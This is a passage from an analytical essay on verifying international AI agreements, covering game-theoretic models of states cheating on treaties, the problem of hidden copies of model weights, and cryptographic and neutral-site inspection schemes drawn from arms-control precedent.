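Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. Neither side gains by cheating if

U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W | D) < 1.

In Aarne and Petrie's example, U(W) is 1.5 and P(doom) is 0.1, so cheating is worthwhile only if the first to cheat has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. They chose 1.5 as a compromise between states that always want more and states that mainly want to keep what they have. For P(doom), they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They double that figure because the risk should be higher without coordination.

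The answer depends heavily on U(W). If winning is worth 2, the threshold drops from 74 per cent to 56, although a P(doom) of one third would bring it back to 75. If P(doom) is above 1 − 1/U(W), cheating never pays. (Aarne and Petrie print this limit as 1/U(W), which is the same only when U(W) is 2.)

The paper acknowledges several simplifications in its model. The model treats losing to a human rival and being destroyed by AI as equally bad, but states would probably rather lose to the rival, so the model can make cheating look less tempting than it is. It has no partial victories, and any detected violation ends the agreement, whether it is a refused inspection or a secret data centre. It also assumes the agreement treats both sides equally, though a bloc that is far ahead might not join without concessions.

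The model asks whether a state should cheat on an honest rival, but a suspicious state also has to consider that its rival may have cheated already. A small extension covers this. Let *p* be its suspicion and *w* the chance that the first cheat wins, and suppose that if both have cheated, each is equally likely to win. With the example values, winning is worth 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35 after allowing for catastrophe, and the state's prospects are

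keep the agreement: (1 − *p*) + 1.35*p*(1 − *w*)

break it: 1.35*w*(1 − *p*) + 0.675*p*.

The state does better to keep the agreement when its suspicion, *p*, is below (1 − 1.35*w*) / 0.325. That threshold is 38 per cent if *w* is 0.65, but only 17 per cent if *w* is 0.70. At *w* = 0.70, the state would therefore break the agreement at 29 per cent suspicion and keep it at 4 per cent.

A hidden copy raises *w*, because its owner starts the race with a finished model. A cluster of 16 chips would not win a race, but the owner may have far more chips in its declared data centres. Aarne and Petrie warn that if an agreement only verifies behaviour, states keep large amounts of computing power that they could immediately switch to forbidden uses. A state with a hidden copy could load the forbidden model in minutes.

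### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections anywhere at any time might lower suspicion much further. But *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the main obstacle to arms control is that such inspections also expose secrets a rival could use in a conflict.

Their model has a state that might arm in secret and a rival that monitors it. Without inspectors, a deal holds if

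δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. *S* is what the two sides save by having a deal, *G* is how much better off a cheat is if it succeeds than if it is caught and punished, *k* is the cost of the effort, and δ is the weight the cheat gives to the next period. The left side is the largest reward the rival could offer for compliance, multiplied by the chance that the cheat would lose it. The right side is the expected profit from cheating.

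Inspectors raise τ, which makes cheating less attractive. But the more they see, the better the rival would do in a war or an arms race, and at some point it would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal. Monitoring therefore has to be extensive enough to reassure the rival but limited enough to keep the inspected state safe. If no level of monitoring does both, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several periods. Between the world wars, France insisted on inspections to be sure of Germany's military inferiority, while Britain resisted them because they might reveal its own weaknesses. Limits on large warships succeeded because spies could check them without inspections. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside.

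They also compare a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons with a ban on turning it into weapons. Production is slow and takes place at a few large plants. Building the weapons is quicker, needs less space and could happen at many military bases, so verifying a ban on it requires much more intrusive inspections. Training a large model is more like production, and hiding a finished one is more like building the weapons, because the drive that stores it could be in any building that holds other secrets.

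The formula also fits a finished AI model badly. Hiding a copy costs almost nothing and nearly always succeeds, so *k* is close to 0 and λ is close to 1. The term containing τ almost disappears, and the condition becomes roughly *S* ≥ *G*, however good the monitoring is. Coe and Vaynman designed the formula for slower efforts, where monitoring works by catching a cheat that is still building its weapon. A state with a hidden copy has nothing left to build. They also assume that everyone learns immediately when an effort succeeds, but a hidden file could stay secret for years, which makes the problem worse.

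States can also leave out of a treaty whatever they cannot agree to inspect. According to an article in War on the Rocks, negotiators failed to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests and signed a treaty that excluded underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive verification. An AI agreement could similarly limit training runs and large groups of chips without guaranteeing that no forbidden weights exist.

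### Can cryptography or a neutral site ease the trade-off?

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Harack and colleagues point out that a method showing only whether a state had complied might avoid any trade-off between transparency and security.

Such proofs usually refer to a cryptographic commitment, a short string the prover publishes beforehand that fixes the content of some data without disclosing it. The prover could then show, while keeping the weights secret, that they came from a declared training run or that the file it encrypted under a joint key was the real model. But a commitment, like a matching fingerprint, cannot show how many copies exist.

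*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes a digital passport for each warhead, made of linked cryptographic commitments that record its movements and changes of status. Inspectors could follow the declared stock without learning all its details. A passport for a model would track only the declared copy.

Harack and colleagues propose using a neutral data centre to check a rival's computing, much as the secure facility does in the traffic-gateway design. The prover and verifier would first inspect the hardware at both the prover's data centre and the neutral one. Both the prover's data and the verifier's tests would stay secret. The neutral site would then have to delete the prover's data verifiably, which poses the deletion problem again, but in easier conditions, because both sides have inspected the site before any data arrive. The scheme cannot fully check computations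 that use outside tools such as the internet, since data could leave through them. Harack and colleagues think it could make the trade-off workable for most of the agreements they examine. They also advise keeping AI data centres away from sensitive sites where possible, because a declared data centre in an industrial park can admit inspectors without exposing a missile base.

These measures make declared sites easier to inspect, which helps with a monitored run. They do little for a run that inspectors discover late, because cryptographic proofs cover declared computation, and a hidden copy of the weights involves none.

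### How much doubt can an agreement live with?

Arms control has never eliminated doubt. When the US Senate considered the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, Secretary of State George Shultz testified that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification", but argued that the treaty's successive layers of checks were good enough. The CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* defined the aim of verification as detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond.

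Fetter and Oelrich (2010) apply a similar standard to the elimination of all nuclear weapons. They consider verification adequate if states can tolerate the remaining uncertainty, given the measures to protect against, reverse and punish cheating. Fetter (1998) argued that verification can never replace good relations, but that steady reassurance can build the trust needed for further cuts. On this view, a verifier whose suspicion has fallen from 30 per cent to 4 per cent should not reject a deal because of the remaining 4 per cent.

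The opposing view is that those precedents mostly concern weapons whose number matters. A few hidden missiles would not have changed the balance between two states with thousands of warheads. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because cheating matters more at zero. Hidden stocks of warheads or nuclear material are the biggest single challenge in verifying disarmament, according to remarks published by the Carnegie Endowment (2011). A hidden model is even harder to tolerate, because its owner can copy it.

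Which view is right depends partly on what the agreement is meant to prevent. If states fear that one of them will gain a military advantage, a hidden copy matters less when the others have lawful models of similar ability, or sealed copies they could open if a rival cheated. Controlling chips would limit the advantage further. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the United States and China could track down 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million chips, so about 300,000 would remain hidden. That is enough to run nearly 19,000 copies of a hidden model on 16 chips each, but far fewer chips than the inspected states would have between them.

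If a state fears that the model could cause a catastrophe simply by running, an advantage in chips gives little protection, and a 4 per cent chance that a copy survives may be far too high. Doubt about a hidden copy would also last longer under a strict agreement. Lawful models soon overtake such a copy when AI is advancing quickly, but a treaty that halted progress would keep it valuable for years.
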